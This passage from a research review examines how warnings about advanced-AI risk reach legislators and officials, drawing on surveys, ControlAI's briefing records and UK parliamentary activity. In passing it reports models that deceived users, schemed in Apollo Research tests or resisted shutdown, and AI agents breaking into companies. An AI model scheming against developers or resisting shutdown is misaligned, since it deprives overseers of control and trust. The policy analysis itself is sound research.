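None of these experiments shows what would persuade a legislator. Participants read a headline or a short text alone and could not ask questions. A legislator in a 45-minute meeting can ask why a company would build something it can't control, hear the answer and object to it. Legislators also have powers that the public lacks, so a problem that makes most readers feel helpless may prompt a legislator to write a bill. Warnings about extinction could therefore persuade legislators even if they fail to persuade the public to sign a petition. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* reports ControlAI's record of 125 British politicians signing a statement that recognises the risk of extinction, which is at least compatible with this.

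A message can also mobilise the public without persuading policymakers. One about electricity bills might fill a town hall without persuading a minister who has promised to attract data centres and already knows the objections. She might respond to the crowd by moving the planned data centre to another site.

Researchers could study both routes in one experiment by randomising constituencies instead of individuals. They could run advertisements about environmental harms in some constituencies, about loss of control in others, and none in the rest, then count the letters legislators receive and track what those legislators say and which bills they sponsor. Unlike a survey of the public, this experiment could show whether advertisements about loss of control produce fewer letters but more legislative action per letter. If so, campaigners would have to decide which they needed more.

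## Surveys of what officials believe and rank as urgent

An official may ignore a warning about advanced AI because she doesn't believe it, doesn't know enough to judge it, or accepts it but has more urgent work. Campaigners need to know which reason is most common. Better evidence might persuade an official who doubts the warning, and a briefing might help one who has never considered the subject, but neither would do much for one who already agrees and has no time.

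Surveys can separate these explanations only if they ask officials what they will work on. Most instead ask how serious a risk is.

### Rated first and ranked tenth

Take an invented state legislator with ten issues on her desk. She rates each from 0 to 10 for seriousness, allowing for both how bad the harm would be and how likely it is. She gives loss of control over AI a 10, more than anything else. Then she has to divide her staff's time, and suppose she does it by this rule:

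$$\text{priority} = \frac{\text{seriousness} \times \text{chance of making a difference (\%)}}{\text{staff hours needed}}$$

| Issue | Seriousness | Chance of making a difference | Hours | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital closure | 7 | 20% | 40 | 3.5 |
| Bridge repairs | 6 | 30% | 60 | 3.0 |
| School funding | 8 | 10% | 40 | 2.0 |
| Housing costs | 8 | 5% | 25 | 1.6 |
| Opioid deaths | 9 | 6% | 45 | 1.2 |
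| Property tax | 5 | 10% | 50 | 1.0 |
| Contaminated water | 7 | 4% | 35 | 0.8 |
| Prison staffing | 5 | 6% | 50 | 0.6 |
| Data centres' effect on power bills | 4 | 5% | 50 | 0.4 |
| Loss of control over AI | 10 | 1% | 50 | 0.2 |

Many legislators probably make a rough version of this judgement, though none actually calculates it. Loss of control comes last because one state legislator can do little about it and would need a lot of time to work out a proposal. A more alarming briefing wouldn't raise its score, since she already gives it the highest rating on the scale. A finished bill that took her staff only 10 hours to check would raise the score to 1.0, level with property tax. If an accident then raised her chance of making a difference to 5 percent, the score would be 5.0, putting AI at the top of her list.

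A colleague who thinks loss of control is science fiction might rate it 1 and also rank it tenth. A ranking alone would not distinguish the two legislators, and a rating alone would show that she was alarmed but not that she planned to do nothing.

To learn how urgent an official considers AI, a survey could ask, "Which three of these ten issues will your office spend the most time on in the next six months?" Anyone who leaves AI out should then be asked why. The options could be that the risk is too unlikely, that they don't know enough, that someone else is responsible, that they could do nothing useful, or that other issues are more pressing. Researchers should also shuffle the list for each person, because people may favour options near the top.

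### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

The best sample of officials comes from American local government. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports two rounds of a survey for which the nonprofit CivicPulse drew random samples of elected officials from counties, municipalities and townships with more than 1,000 residents. In spring 2022, 524 officials completed the survey, and another 504 did so in spring 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. Because the samples were separate, they can show a change in the group but not in any individual. The main text gives no response rate, and officials interested in AI may have been more likely to respond.

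Agreement with the statement "AI should be regulated by the government" rose from 56 to 74 percent. The margin of error on that change is about 6 points, so the rise is unlikely to be due to chance. Support rose from 43 to 68 percent among Republicans and from 75 to 84 percent among Democrats, but the difference between these two increases was not statistically significant.

How much their view of the risk changed is less clear. The share who expected AI's overall effect up to 2100 to be negative rose from 35 to 55 percent, and the share who expected a positive effect fell from 37 to 22 percent. But Hatz and colleagues found no significant change in what officials expected for any particular impact, such as jobs, surveillance or the strength of democracy. They showed each person only some of these questions to keep the survey short, so for an impact that half the sample saw, they could easily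 have missed a shift of less than about 9 points. Still, officials seem to have become much keener on regulation without becoming much more worried about any one harm on the list. Hatz and colleagues can't rule out that something other than ChatGPT caused these changes.

Over both years, 83 percent expected AI to increase surveillance, 69 percent expected more misinformation and 53 percent expected a weaker American democracy. The reported impacts did not include loss of control, so these figures provide little evidence about views on advanced AI in particular.

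Two other questions bear more directly on why officials don't act. Just over half disagreed that they would feel "adequately informed" if they had to make decisions about AI in their position. And 57 percent thought their local government was unlikely to have to make any such decisions in the next few years. That view is reasonable, since a township council can hardly license a company that trains frontier models. But an official who holds it can support regulation while seeing it as entirely someone else's job.

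### State legislators who agreed on the risk

Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff surveyed state legislators even earlier, from December 2021 to early 2022, as a follow-up to the experiment with narratives and fact sheets. *How New Issues Become Polarized* reports that they emailed 7,355 legislators and got answers from 129 offices in 44 states, a response rate of just under 2 percent. Staff could answer on a legislator's behalf.

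With so few replies, a small group of enthusiasts could dominate the results. If a tenth of the offices cared about AI and 10 percent of those replied, compared with 0.8 percent of the rest, the enthusiasts would supply more than half the answers. The sample resembled all state legislators in tenure, gender and chamber, but it was 65 percent Republican, compared with 54 percent of legislators overall. Nobody knows how its interest in AI compared with theirs.

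Of those who replied, 65 percent thought it better to start regulating AI now than to wait. When asked about AI's social and ethical risks, 73 percent chose the statement that they are "a major concern" over the statement that they would not be too difficult to address. Neither question had a middle option. Separately, 96 percent agreed that AI "should be carefully managed", a statement that almost nobody could object to. The survey's introduction described AI with examples such as spam filters, skin cancer diagnosis and facial recognition, so respondents were probably not thinking about superintelligence.

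Jacobson and colleagues found no significant difference between the parties on these general questions, but only about 43 of the respondents were Democrats, so the survey could have missed a gap of 15 points or more. The parties differed clearly over remedies. Two-thirds of Democrats wanted formal government regulation, compared with 38 percent of Republicans, and Republicans were 31 points less supportive of expanding the government's own expertise in AI. In the much larger sample of local officials, the parties also had similar expectations of AI's effects but differed widely over policy.

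Jacobson and colleagues also asked how much of a priority AI should be for state governments compared with topics such as healthcare, education and immigration, with answers from "much lower" to "much higher". They used the answers in a statistical analysis of what drives legislators' opinions, but they don't report in their results section how many legislators chose each answer. Those counts would be more useful to an advocate than the 96 percent figure.

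### What turns AI into a party issue

An official may also rank AI low because acting on it would mean a fight with her own party. Jacobson and colleagues identify four things that can trigger partisanship on a new issue: how people define the problem, which policy tool they propose, who takes part in the debate, and which policy subsystem the issue falls into. A policy subsystem is an area such as criminal justice or insurance, with its own specialists, interest groups and usual arguments. They studied these triggers in laws that three states passed between 2019 and 2022.

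Idaho's 2019 bill dealt with algorithms that help courts decide whom to release before trial. Supporters first argued that these tools could introduce racial bias, and the bill required proof that they were free of it. One legislator denied that such bias existed, and a representative of defence lawyers called the danger theoretical and said that the existing bail system was unfair to the poor. The sponsor, a Republican, then argued instead that nobody could see how much weight the software gave each factor. The legislature dropped the requirement about bias, kept a rule that opened the tools' documentation to public inspection, and passed the bill unanimously. A trade association of bail insurers was central to drafting the bill. Its members stood to lose business if courts released more people without bail.

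In Illinois, opposition to regulating AI in hiring depended on the policy tool. A 2019 law requiring employers to notify applicants and get their consent before using AI to assess video interviews passed with support from both parties. Two years later, an amendment required companies that relied only on AI to select people for in-person interviews to report applicants' race and ethnicity. The amendment carried no penalties, but a small group of Republicans voted against it, and some legislators called the reporting a burden on small businesses.

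Colorado passed two laws with very different votes. In 2021, ten insurance associations opposed a bill on discrimination by insurers' algorithms, and twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it. No academic testified, and the vote followed party lines. In 2022, six academics testified for a bill to restrict the use of facial recognition by the police and public schools. Only two witnesses opposed it, from a security trade association and the facial recognition company Clearview AI. Several Republicans supported this bill, although it was the stricter of the two.

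Jacobson and colleagues think the facial recognition bill did better partly because it combined policing with education, so legislators didn't treat it as another argument about criminal justice. They call this "subsystem shopping", which means trying to place an issue in the policy area where it has the best prospects. It resembles the older idea of venue shopping, in which advocates choose a favourable committee, court or agency, but subsystem shoppers try to change how people classify the issue, which may then determine which committee considers it.

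The case studies show that these triggers are plausible, but not how much each one matters. Colorado's two bills differed in the problem, the tool, the witnesses and the policy area all at once. The bill's drafters may also have included schools simply because schools used facial recognition. And the study covers only bills that became law, so it leaves out any that partisanship blocked, as Jacobson and colleagues acknowledge.

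An advocate might take the issue of loss of control to the computer security subsystem, where the parties have fewer old quarrels than over race or policing. But each subsystem has its usual remedies, and legislators who work on computer security will think of software repairs and incident reports before licences for developers. An advocate who wants licences might do better with the people who regulate medicines or aircraft, even if more of them object to new rules.

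Jacobson and colleagues also suspect that some early agreement was shallow. Republicans may have accepted disclosure rules to prevent stronger ones, while Democrats may have accepted them as a first step. The researchers expect agreement to become harder as AI companies coordinate their lobbying and the proposed rules become stricter.

### National security practitioners in 2026

The most recent of these surveys also deals most directly with advanced AI. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, ran it from 30 April to 15 July 2026 with funding from the Future of Life Institute. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports that the researchers sent 350 invitations through professional networks, asked participants to suggest others, and offered $150 for a completed survey. 111 people, or 32 percent, finished it. Sixteen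 of them answered in an interview, where they may have felt some pressure to sound responsible.

Of the 111 respondents, 87 percent worked or had worked for the US government, with a median of ten years' service. Because 85 percent worked on AI's risks or opportunities as part of their job, they were not typical officials. The survey is therefore useful for learning what specialists think, but not how officials who work on other issues rank AI. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues warn that the sample probably overrepresents people who consider AI an important issue.

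Respondents gave a median date of 2032 for "AGI-like" systems, which the survey defined as having human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains. Eighty percent expected them by 2035. The median date for systems far beyond human ability was 2038, though twenty people said these would never arrive. In written comments, some respondents rejected these categories as unhelpful for policy or as a way for companies to attract investment.

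The survey's median estimate of the probability of AI operating outside human control within ten years was 33 percent, and the middle half of answers ran from 15 to 75 percent. Yet most respondents put the chance of AI causing a catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people before 2050 below 10 percent, and a majority put the chance of extinction within 50 years below 1 percent. Respondents who gave a high figure for AI outside human control must often have had something milder in mind, perhaps an agent that briefly ignores its instructions, so it would be misleading for an advocate to quote the 33 percent as the chance of a disaster.

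The survey asked how much catastrophic risk society should accept in return for the economic and strategic benefits of leading in AI. Fifty-six people gave concrete answers to both this question and the one about a catastrophe before 2050. Among them, 45 percent put the risk in a higher range than they considered acceptable, 16 percent put it in the same range and 39 percent put it lower. The report's foreword describes a majority of respondents as putting the risk at or above their own limit. That majority is 34 people, or 61 percent of the 56 but only 31 percent of everyone surveyed. Nine of the 34 chose the same range twice, so their estimate could have been slightly above or below their limit. The 2050 question covered any catastrophe caused by AI, including a deliberate attack, not just loss of control.

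Even this group, despite its concern, did not agree on slowing development. Asked to weigh speed against safety, 32 percent leaned towards safety, 29 percent towards speed, and 38 percent chose a balance. They agreed much more about specific prohibitions. Ninety-six percent said humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons, and 70 percent opposed letting AI start military actions that could escalate a conflict between states. These officials may find it easier to support a ban on a specific dangerous use than to decide how much risk is acceptable.

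The survey asked respondents to rank threats from AI, but not to rank AI against other problems such as a war over Taiwan, a shortage of munitions or the next pandemic. Seventy-two percent put misuse by adversaries among their top three AI threats, 51 percent included automated disinformation, and 39 percent included people gradually ceding agency to AI. Everyone saw the options in the same order, which may have raised the percentages for those near the top.

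Fieldwork ended six days before OpenAI published its account of the security incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If the researchers asked the same people the same questions again, they could use these results as a baseline to see whether a real intrusion by AI agents changed the answers, though other news since July would make the cause of any change hard to isolate.

### Disbelief, ignorance or competing priorities

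Disbelief in AI risk seems a weak explanation for how the officials in these surveys rank it. Most local officials and state legislators who answered already saw serious risks in AI, and the security specialists gave fairly early dates for very capable systems. Some British politicians have taken a similar position. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to a parliamentary question, junior technology minister Narayan (2025) accepted that the possibility of superintelligence "must be taken seriously". Three months later, in an answer about the government's preparations for loss of control, Narayan (2026) said more cautiously that many experts take the possibility seriously. Fortune (2026) reports that more than 125 British lawmakers back ControlAI's campaign to have superintelligence treated as a security threat, but this doesn't show that any of them would put AI ahead of issues such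 as hospitals. Doubters are less likely to back such a campaign or fill in a long survey about AI, so disbelief may be more common than these sources suggest.

The evidence that officials know little about AI is stronger. Local officials said so of themselves, and many of the security specialists said that their colleagues underestimate how fast AI is advancing and that senior officials lack technical expertise. The local officials' admission counts for more, because specialists in any subject tend to think that others neglect it. But knowing little about AI doesn't seem to stop officials from wanting to regulate it. Support for regulation among local officials reached 74 percent, even though most of them felt too poorly informed to make decisions.

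Competing priorities would explain why officials can express concern year after year and do little, but researchers have hardly measured them. The local officials' belief that AI decisions wouldn't reach them also fits this explanation. Several of the security specialists also said that no framework or process exists for turning a warning sign of loss of control into a decision, so even an official who put AI first might not know what to do next.

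A survey could test whether disbelief or competing priorities is the main obstacle by asking officials to rate the severity of loss of control, rank AI against other issues and give a reason. If disbelief is the main obstacle, officials who rate loss of control as severe should be much more likely than others to list AI among the issues their office will work on. If competing priorities are the obstacle, the two groups should be about equally likely to list it, and the officials who do work on AI should mostly be those who have an AI bill to consider or sit on a committee that requires it.

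## Records kept by people who brief lawmakers

An advocate who meets a lawmaker can ask for something specific and record whether the lawmaker does it, whereas people who tell a pollster that AI worries them don't have to do anything about it. These records now cover several hundred conversations about extinction, but the advocates who keep them have an interest in showing that the conversations worked.

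The fullest record comes from ControlAI, where García Martínez works. The group campaigns for governments to prohibit superintelligence, and it had no contacts in the UK's parliaments when it began approaching their members in late 2024. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez counts more than 150 meetings between September 2024 and February 2026, including 140 first briefings. She met lawmakers at 126 of the first briefings and only their staff at the other 14. MPs and their offices made up 42 percent of the sample, members of the House of Lords 35 percent, and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures 22 percent.

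### How a briefing runs

At first García Martínez looked for parliamentarians with a known interest in AI, but this was slow and reached few people. Writing to lawmakers with no known interest worked better than she expected. She kept writing to those who didn't reply, because she thought a reply depended on her message being near the top of the inbox at the right moment. Nobody got angry, and some thanked her.

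A policy adviser opens the meeting with the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI and hands over the list of signatories. If she herself said that AI could end humanity, the lawmaker would ask how, and she has little standing to answer. Once the lawmaker has seen the names of Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of the leading AI companies, the two can discuss why these people are worried. Some lawmakers suspect the executives of exaggerating to attract investment. She replies that Hinton left Google to speak freely, and that some company employees were willing to give up millions of dollars in shares to speak freely too.

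Next she explains that developers train AI systems instead of programming them line by line. She sums this up as "grown, not built", a phrase lawmakers can repeat to constituents. Many lawmakers were very surprised to learn that when a system deceives its users or resists being shut down, no engineer programmed it to.

This explanation has to come before the evidence, because some listeners assume that a machine must be conscious or evil to scheme against its developers. She then describes experiments by Apollo Research, a testing organisation, in which leading models schemed, and brings newspaper articles about the experiments. She also makes the product-safety argument, using bridges and drugs as examples. To show public support, she cites a YouGov poll, run with ControlAI, in which 87 percent of respondents wanted AI developers to prove their systems safe before release.

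The briefing ends with a request. One parliamentarian interrupted an early version to say, "I can go home very aware and still not know what to do." Since then, García Martínez has mentioned earlier in the briefing what a lawmaker could do next. The parliamentarian's remark fits the argument in framing theory that a warning without a remedy is hard to use.

Her notes also record objections, whereas the surveys rarely cover why officials doubt a risk. A staff member told her that ChatGPT was only good for chicken recipes. One parliamentarian trusted company boards to stop any dangerous project. Others thought the task hopeless, since governments had failed even to get videos of suicides off the internet. More evidence about extinction would not answer at least two of these objections. She noticed few differences between parties. A background in computer science, or an interest in other problems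 that require international cooperation, seemed to matter more.

Lawmakers are polite and almost never say that a meeting wasted their time, so García Martínez judges how it went by what they do. She notices when someone writes a note straight after a key point or asks to keep an article. She gives more weight to offers to introduce a colleague or sponsor an event in Parliament, because lawmakers risk something by making them. A lawmaker who recommends a tedious briefing to a colleague, for example, loses a little goodwill.

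### The word nobody would sign

ControlAI asks lawmakers to sign a short statement. The statement says that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority. It also says that specialised AI benefits growth and medicine, but warns that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". Signatories ask the UK to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems.

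When ControlAI showed a draft statement to some MPs and staff members, they all predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". García Martínez admits she sometimes believed them. ControlAI kept the word because the experts had used it, and by 5 May 2026 the statement had 125 signatories.

The prediction was clearly wrong, but the word could still put some people off. ControlAI doesn't report offering any lawmakers a statement without it, so its records don't rule this out. A statement that mentioned only national security might have attracted 200 names, or fewer than 125 if it had seemed less important.

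The wording also makes signing easier than the early advice suggests. The sentence about extinction is a report of what other people have said, so a lawmaker can endorse it without holding any view on how likely extinction is. In the last sentence, signatories ask the government to do something it had already promised, which a Labour member could support without rebelling. The statement does not mention a ban, so it would be wrong to count the 125 as supporters of one, although ControlAI has increasingly argued for a ban in its later conversations.

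García Martínez concludes that campaigners should demand much more evidence before giving up a message they care deeply about than before changing a minor one. This worked out well for ControlAI, but a campaign with a hopeless message could follow the same rule and continue for years.

### What the numbers count

In May 2025 García Martínez reported that one in three of the lawmakers she had met had signed. A year later lgonza (a member of the volunteer group Torchbearer Community) and a co-author put the rate at about 48.5 percent. Their rate covers only politicians who had not yet given their support when a meeting took place, so it excludes anyone who signed by email without a meeting or in person before the meeting started.

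At a rate of 48.5 percent, the roughly 160 meetings held by then would have produced about 78 of the 125 signatures, and fewer if some meetings were follow-ups. The other 47 or so signatories, more than a third, apparently signed without a briefing, so dividing 125 by 160 gives a rate that is far too high (78 percent). Emails from constituents produced only 5 to 10 signatures, according to the evaluation, so most of the rest probably responded to an email from ControlAI or a word from a colleague. Their signatures are weaker evidence that they have heard and understood the argument.

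The rise from a third to nearly half may mean that the briefing improved. It's also possible that later meetings came through introductions and so involved friendlier people, or that some lawmakers who were briefed in early 2025 took months to decide.

Of the 125 signatories, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the two Houses, and 32 sat in the devolved legislatures. That gives about 46 MPs, or 7 percent of the House of Commons. The evaluation's figure for ControlAI's reach, about 8.9 percent of all parliamentarians, implies a total of about 1,400, which is roughly the membership of the two Houses at Westminster. The calculation seems to count the devolved signatories but leave their legislatures out of the total. For Westminster alone, the share would be about 6.6 percent.

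García Martínez describes three phases of growth. The first ten supporters were the hardest to get, because ControlAI was still learning to explain itself and nobody else had signed. From ten to about 40 or 50, support grew steadily as she gave more briefings. After that, supporters began introducing colleagues, more constituents wrote in, and each new signature took less work. Zelizer's finding that a briefing can influence the legislator in the next office makes this plausible. In early 2026 she wrote that the message was spreading "faster and faster", but the published totals suggest that signatures had already slowed.

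| Date | Signatories | Average gain per month since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-May 2025 | About 24 | 4 |
| December 2025 | Just over 100 | 11 |
| 5 May 2026 | 125 | 5 |

The first total is a third of 70 and may be slightly low. Its monthly gain assumes a start in November 2024. In late July, Fortune still put the number at more than 125. Perhaps the most sympathetic lawmakers had signed by then, or ControlAI's small team (about three people work on the UK's parliaments) had turned to other work. García Martínez was also thinking of speeches and questions, which did become more common.

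### Debates, an amendment and a bill

The website Parallel Parliament (2026) republishes the records of two House of Lords debates on advanced AI. On 8 January 2026, the Conservative Lord Fairfax asked what the government was doing to keep advanced AI controllable, and quoted the head of MI5 on autonomous systems that might evade human oversight. Three weeks later, Lord Hunt, from Labour, asked about plans for an international moratorium on superintelligent AI. Fairfax credited ControlAI with helping him, and Hunt and Baroness Foster thanked it in the second debate. These acknowledgements are better evidence of ControlAI's influence than the timing of the debates.

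Both debates were "questions for short debate", a procedure that ends with a minister's reply and no vote, and no moratorium followed. They did require officials to work on the subject, since a minister had to answer each one and the House of Lords Library, which provides members with impartial research, wrote a briefing for the first. In the second, Baroness Lloyd began by describing AI's "transformative potential" for the UK. The following week Baroness Berger, a leading figure in ControlAI's campaign, asked when the government expected superintelligence. Lord Leong replied for the government that some experts thought AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030.

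In March the Labour MP Alex Sobel, a supporter of the campaign, proposed amendment NC12 to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. He drafted it with advice from ControlAI, and 11 other MPs from Labour, the Conservatives and Plaid Cymru, the Welsh nationalist party, co-sponsored it. The amendment would let a minister order the shutdown of a data centre or AI system in an emergency that threatened critical infrastructure, national security or large numbers of lives. The minister would also have to report on possible causes of such emergencies, including the development of superintelligent AI.

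The evaluation calls this the first time that Parliament had considered binding powers against catastrophic AI risk, but also notes that MPs had not yet considered the amendment. It is unclear what later happened to NC12, but Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* reports that the government rejected the idea behind it, an emergency "kill switch" for AI models. On 12 October Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, told MPs that the government would set up a specialist team for major incidents involving AI agents and consider how the cyber bill could better protect essential services. Ministers had accepted that a system might act beyond its instructions, but did not take the power that NC12 offered them.

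By May, the committee that allots time to backbench MPs had approved a debate on advanced AI in Westminster Hall, the Commons' secondary debating room. Parliament had already held a debate on AI safety there in December 2025 (Parallel Parliament, 2025). The new debate seems to have moved to the main chamber. *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) reports that Lake, a Plaid Cymru MP, would lead a backbench debate there on 19 November, and Nation.Cymru's *Plaid Cymru MP urges Burnham to push for global AI safeguards* confirms that he did. An earlier article, *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate* (Mansfield, 2026), had announced a debate for 26 October. Parliament may have postponed that one, since Davies calls November's the first in the chamber on regulating advanced AI.

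ControlAI's most ambitious output was a bill to prohibit the development, deployment and operation of superintelligence, which Sobel introduced on 8 September. According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), ControlAI drafted it. The bill's definition of superintelligence covers any AI system that could seriously damage national security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the relevant human authorities, and does not mention extinction. The bill would also provide for monitoring and restricting the resources that developers could use to build such a system.

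Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support the bill, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). The government refused. Backbenchers' bills rarely become law, especially without government support. MPs were due to debate this one on 13 November, but it's unclear whether they did.

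### How much a signature is worth

Sceptics object that a lawmaker can sign a statement after one meeting to please a courteous visitor, then never think about AI again. ControlAI replies that the first signatories risked looking foolish, and that a public signature shows colleagues that the subject is respectable. This is plausible for the first ten or twenty, but later signatories risked much less because they joined a list that included former ministers.

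The September letter is stronger evidence, because it asked the prime minister for a specific law that his government opposed. It isn't clear how many of its authors had signed the earlier statement. If they all had, most of the Westminster signatories would have gone further within a year or two. But the letter followed a summer in which AI agents broke into real companies, which probably made it easier to sign.

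Critics also say that few signatories have made AI one of their main issues. Sobel clearly has, and he chairs Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, which called for an AI bill and a single regulator in September, according to LBC's *UK 'ill-equipped' to prevent 'serious human rights threats' of AI*. The peers who secured debates have spent time on AI too. The active group may be one or two dozen people. Kingdon's theory suggests that this could be enough to keep a proposal alive, because one committed policy entrepreneur can do more than a hundred passive supporters, but a bill would still need a minister's backing and a majority to pass.

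Anyone could measure this from Parliament's published records by counting each signatory's speeches and questions about advanced AI in the year before and the year after signing, then doing the same for similar members who didn't sign. If most signatories said nothing afterwards, the critics would be right about them.

The favourable evaluation is not independent. Some of ControlAI's staff founded Torchbearer Community and belong to it, ControlAI commented on the draft, and most of the figures came from ControlAI. The evaluators disclose this and invite criticism. Outsiders can check the public signatures but not how many people refused. The evaluation compares the campaign's speed of recruitment with that of eight other British campaigns, which doesn't show what these lawmakers would have done without a briefing.

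To show how much its briefings changed what lawmakers did, ControlAI would have needed a comparison group. The lawmakers who accepted a meeting were probably more interested than the rest, and some would have spoken up in 2026 anyway because of the news. With three people, ControlAI couldn't meet everyone at once, so it could easily have put all the lawmakers in random order and invited half of them six months before the others. Comparing everyone in each half, including those who ignored the invitation, would show how much difference the invitations made. ControlAI could still do this in the countries where it has only just started.

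### Briefings in other countries

By March 2026, ControlAI had briefed 279 lawmakers across all the countries where it works, according to Andrea's (2026) summary of its results. It had also briefed more than 90 congressional offices in the United States. Dividing the number of British signatories by 279 would not give a meaningful signing rate, because the 279 includes lawmakers who were not asked to sign the British statement.

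In the US, the equivalent of about 1.2 full-time staff met 18 members of Congress and aides in more than 90 offices over roughly nine months. Most American briefings were therefore with aides, whereas nine in ten British ones were with lawmakers. An aide may know more about a bill than the lawmaker does, but can't commit the lawmaker to a position during the meeting. ControlAI also says it has helped people send over 195,000 messages to elected officials. That figure measures the campaign's effort and is weak evidence of what the officials did with the messages.

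Miotti says in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that ControlAI has shared a draft bill with congressional offices in both parties. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a similar ban, but it isn't clear whether they used ControlAI's draft. The law firm Pinsent Masons thought such legislation was unlikely to advance against a Republican majority that favours AI development.

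The Canadian record is more encouraging for ControlAI. One employee met 100 lawmakers in about nine months, and Canada's parliament held a series of hearings on AI risk and superintelligence. Andrea says ControlAI's work led to the hearings. The witnesses included two people from ControlAI, Malo Bourgon of MIRI, and two leaders of the Future of Life Institute. Giving evidence to a committee is a considerable gain in access for a campaign with one local employee. It doesn't establish whether Canadian policy changed, and a hearing with mostly like-minded witnesses wouldn't show how the case holds up against an informed opponent.

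García Martínez quotes another American advocate, who writes as Mass_Driver and whose requests were sometimes much narrower. In December 2024 at least five congressional offices were very surprised to learn that existing whistleblower laws didn't cover AI developers. Some of these offices belonged to members of the Judiciary Committee, which could address the gap. A gap in a statute is easier for an office to handle than extinction, since an aide can look up the law and draft an amendment. In April 2025 the director of a district office asked for material explaining what a data centre is. Mass_Driver uses these meetings to argue that AI governance has too many researchers (about three for every advocate) and too few people visiting offices. The meetings show that offices lacked basic facts, but not how many acted on them.

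### Researchers and quiet advisers

Academics who meet parliamentarians often ask for less. *What Evidence Week Taught Us About Engaging with Parliament* (Wymes, 2026) describes a Westminster event where an Oxford team offered briefings of under five minutes on how the UK could secure its own access to the most capable AI. The team spent months preparing a script, but few conversations followed it. Some visitors knew a lot about AI infrastructure, while others were hearing about it for the first time. Their questions ranged from national security to skills, depending on their interests and duties.

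The Oxford team presented AI mainly as something Britain might lack, which fits the competition frame. A supporter of Sobel's bill, quoted by Pinsent Masons, also appealed to sovereignty, but argued that a sovereign country couldn't allow anyone to build superintelligence. Lawmakers who care about sovereignty could hear both arguments and decide that Britain needs more AI, or that it should restrict superintelligence.

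Wymes thinks the relationships that began at the event were perhaps its most valuable result, and says many conversations ended with an exchange of contact details. This is hard to compare with ControlAI's record because visitors weren't asked for a signature or anything else that could be counted. After six months, the team could check how many visitors had asked for further advice, and whether any of that advice had appeared in a speech or committee report.

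Groups that advise officials privately leave even less for outsiders to judge. A civil servant who accepts an adviser's help with a draft may not want that made public, and a success may be one unattributed change to a paragraph. Published records therefore overrepresent campaigns that seek visible commitments. Some critics of ControlAI think that quieter aims, such as more money for the government's AI Security Institute and better testing, would reduce the risk more than calls for a ban. The available records can't show whether they are right, because ControlAI counts its signatures while groups with quieter aims mostly keep no public count of their successes.

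Burnham's change of mind in late 2026 shows how much influence private advice from inside government can have. AI had seemed largely peripheral to him when he took office in July. On 29 November the AI Security Institute warned him in a letter that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. The next day he read from the letter to a committee of MPs, told them that attackers had probably used AI tools against the Department for Work and Pensions, and promised to seek international safeguards. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* quotes a commentator, Tom Ough, who credits the attack and the letter for the change.

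ControlAI had briefed the prime minister's office too, but before Burnham held the job. By December the language of its campaign was common in Parliament. Ed Davey, the leader of the Liberal Democrats, called for a global pause on superintelligent AI. Lynch reports in *AI minister says he's worried about risk of human extinction* that Narayan, asked about human extinction, said he was "incredibly worried about it". Two years of briefings may have made it easier to say such things, but so may the warnings from AI companies' own staff that year. Burnham proposed prompt incident reports, independent checks on companies and a way for people to intervene when systems go wrong. These proposals resemble the binding regulation in ControlAI's original statement more than the ban in its bill.

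## Studies of trust, access and personal connection

Andy Burnham read from the AI Security Institute's letter to MPs the day after the Institute sent it. A stranger who posted the same text to Downing Street would probably have got a form reply weeks later. People in politics often attribute such differences to the sender's relationship with the official. "Relationship" covers at least four kinds of help, and an advocate can have one without the others.

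Access means getting the meeting. Offices receive more requests than they can accept, and whoever manages the schedule tends to favour names they know. Donors may also get to meet more senior people, as the CREDO Action experiment found. But an official can grant a meeting and leave it unconvinced. Being believed matters when she can't check a claim herself and has to judge the speaker instead, as with most claims about how AI systems behave. Labour means doing work that an office has no staff for. An advocate who drafts an amendment helps an official do more about a subject she already cares about, without changing her mind. Vouching happens between colleagues. A legislator who recommends a tedious briefing loses goodwill, so a colleague can rely on her judgement instead of spending an hour forming his own.

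To decide how much to believe a warning, an official can ask whether this person would have given it anyway. If $S$ means that the risk is serious, $N$ that it isn't, and $W$ that the speaker warns her, then

$$\frac{P(S\mid W)}{P(N\mid W)}=\frac{P(S)}{P(N)}\times\frac{P(W\mid S)}{P(W\mid N)}$$

Suppose an official starts by giving the risk a 10 percent chance of being serious. A warning from a speaker who warns about 90 percent of serious risks and 80 percent of trivial ones should raise her estimate only to 11 percent. A warning from one who warns about 60 percent of serious risks and 10 percent of trivial ones should raise it to 40 percent. A group founded to warn about AI will look to many officials like a speaker who warns almost every time, and so will a company lobbyist who says a new rule would eliminate jobs.

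Biased speakers can still be credible. *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?* (Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi, 2014) summarises the conditions theorists have proposed: the speaker wants roughly what the politician wants, the information is costly to send, or the politician can verify it. García Martínez advises advocates to admit when a question is outside their expertise and to say how certain they are. She thinks that sounding confident counts for little in Parliament, where so many people are trying to influence lawmakers. This is one practitioner's opinion, but the formula supports it, because an adviser's warnings are more informative if she sometimes says that a danger is overstated.

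### What researchers say helps

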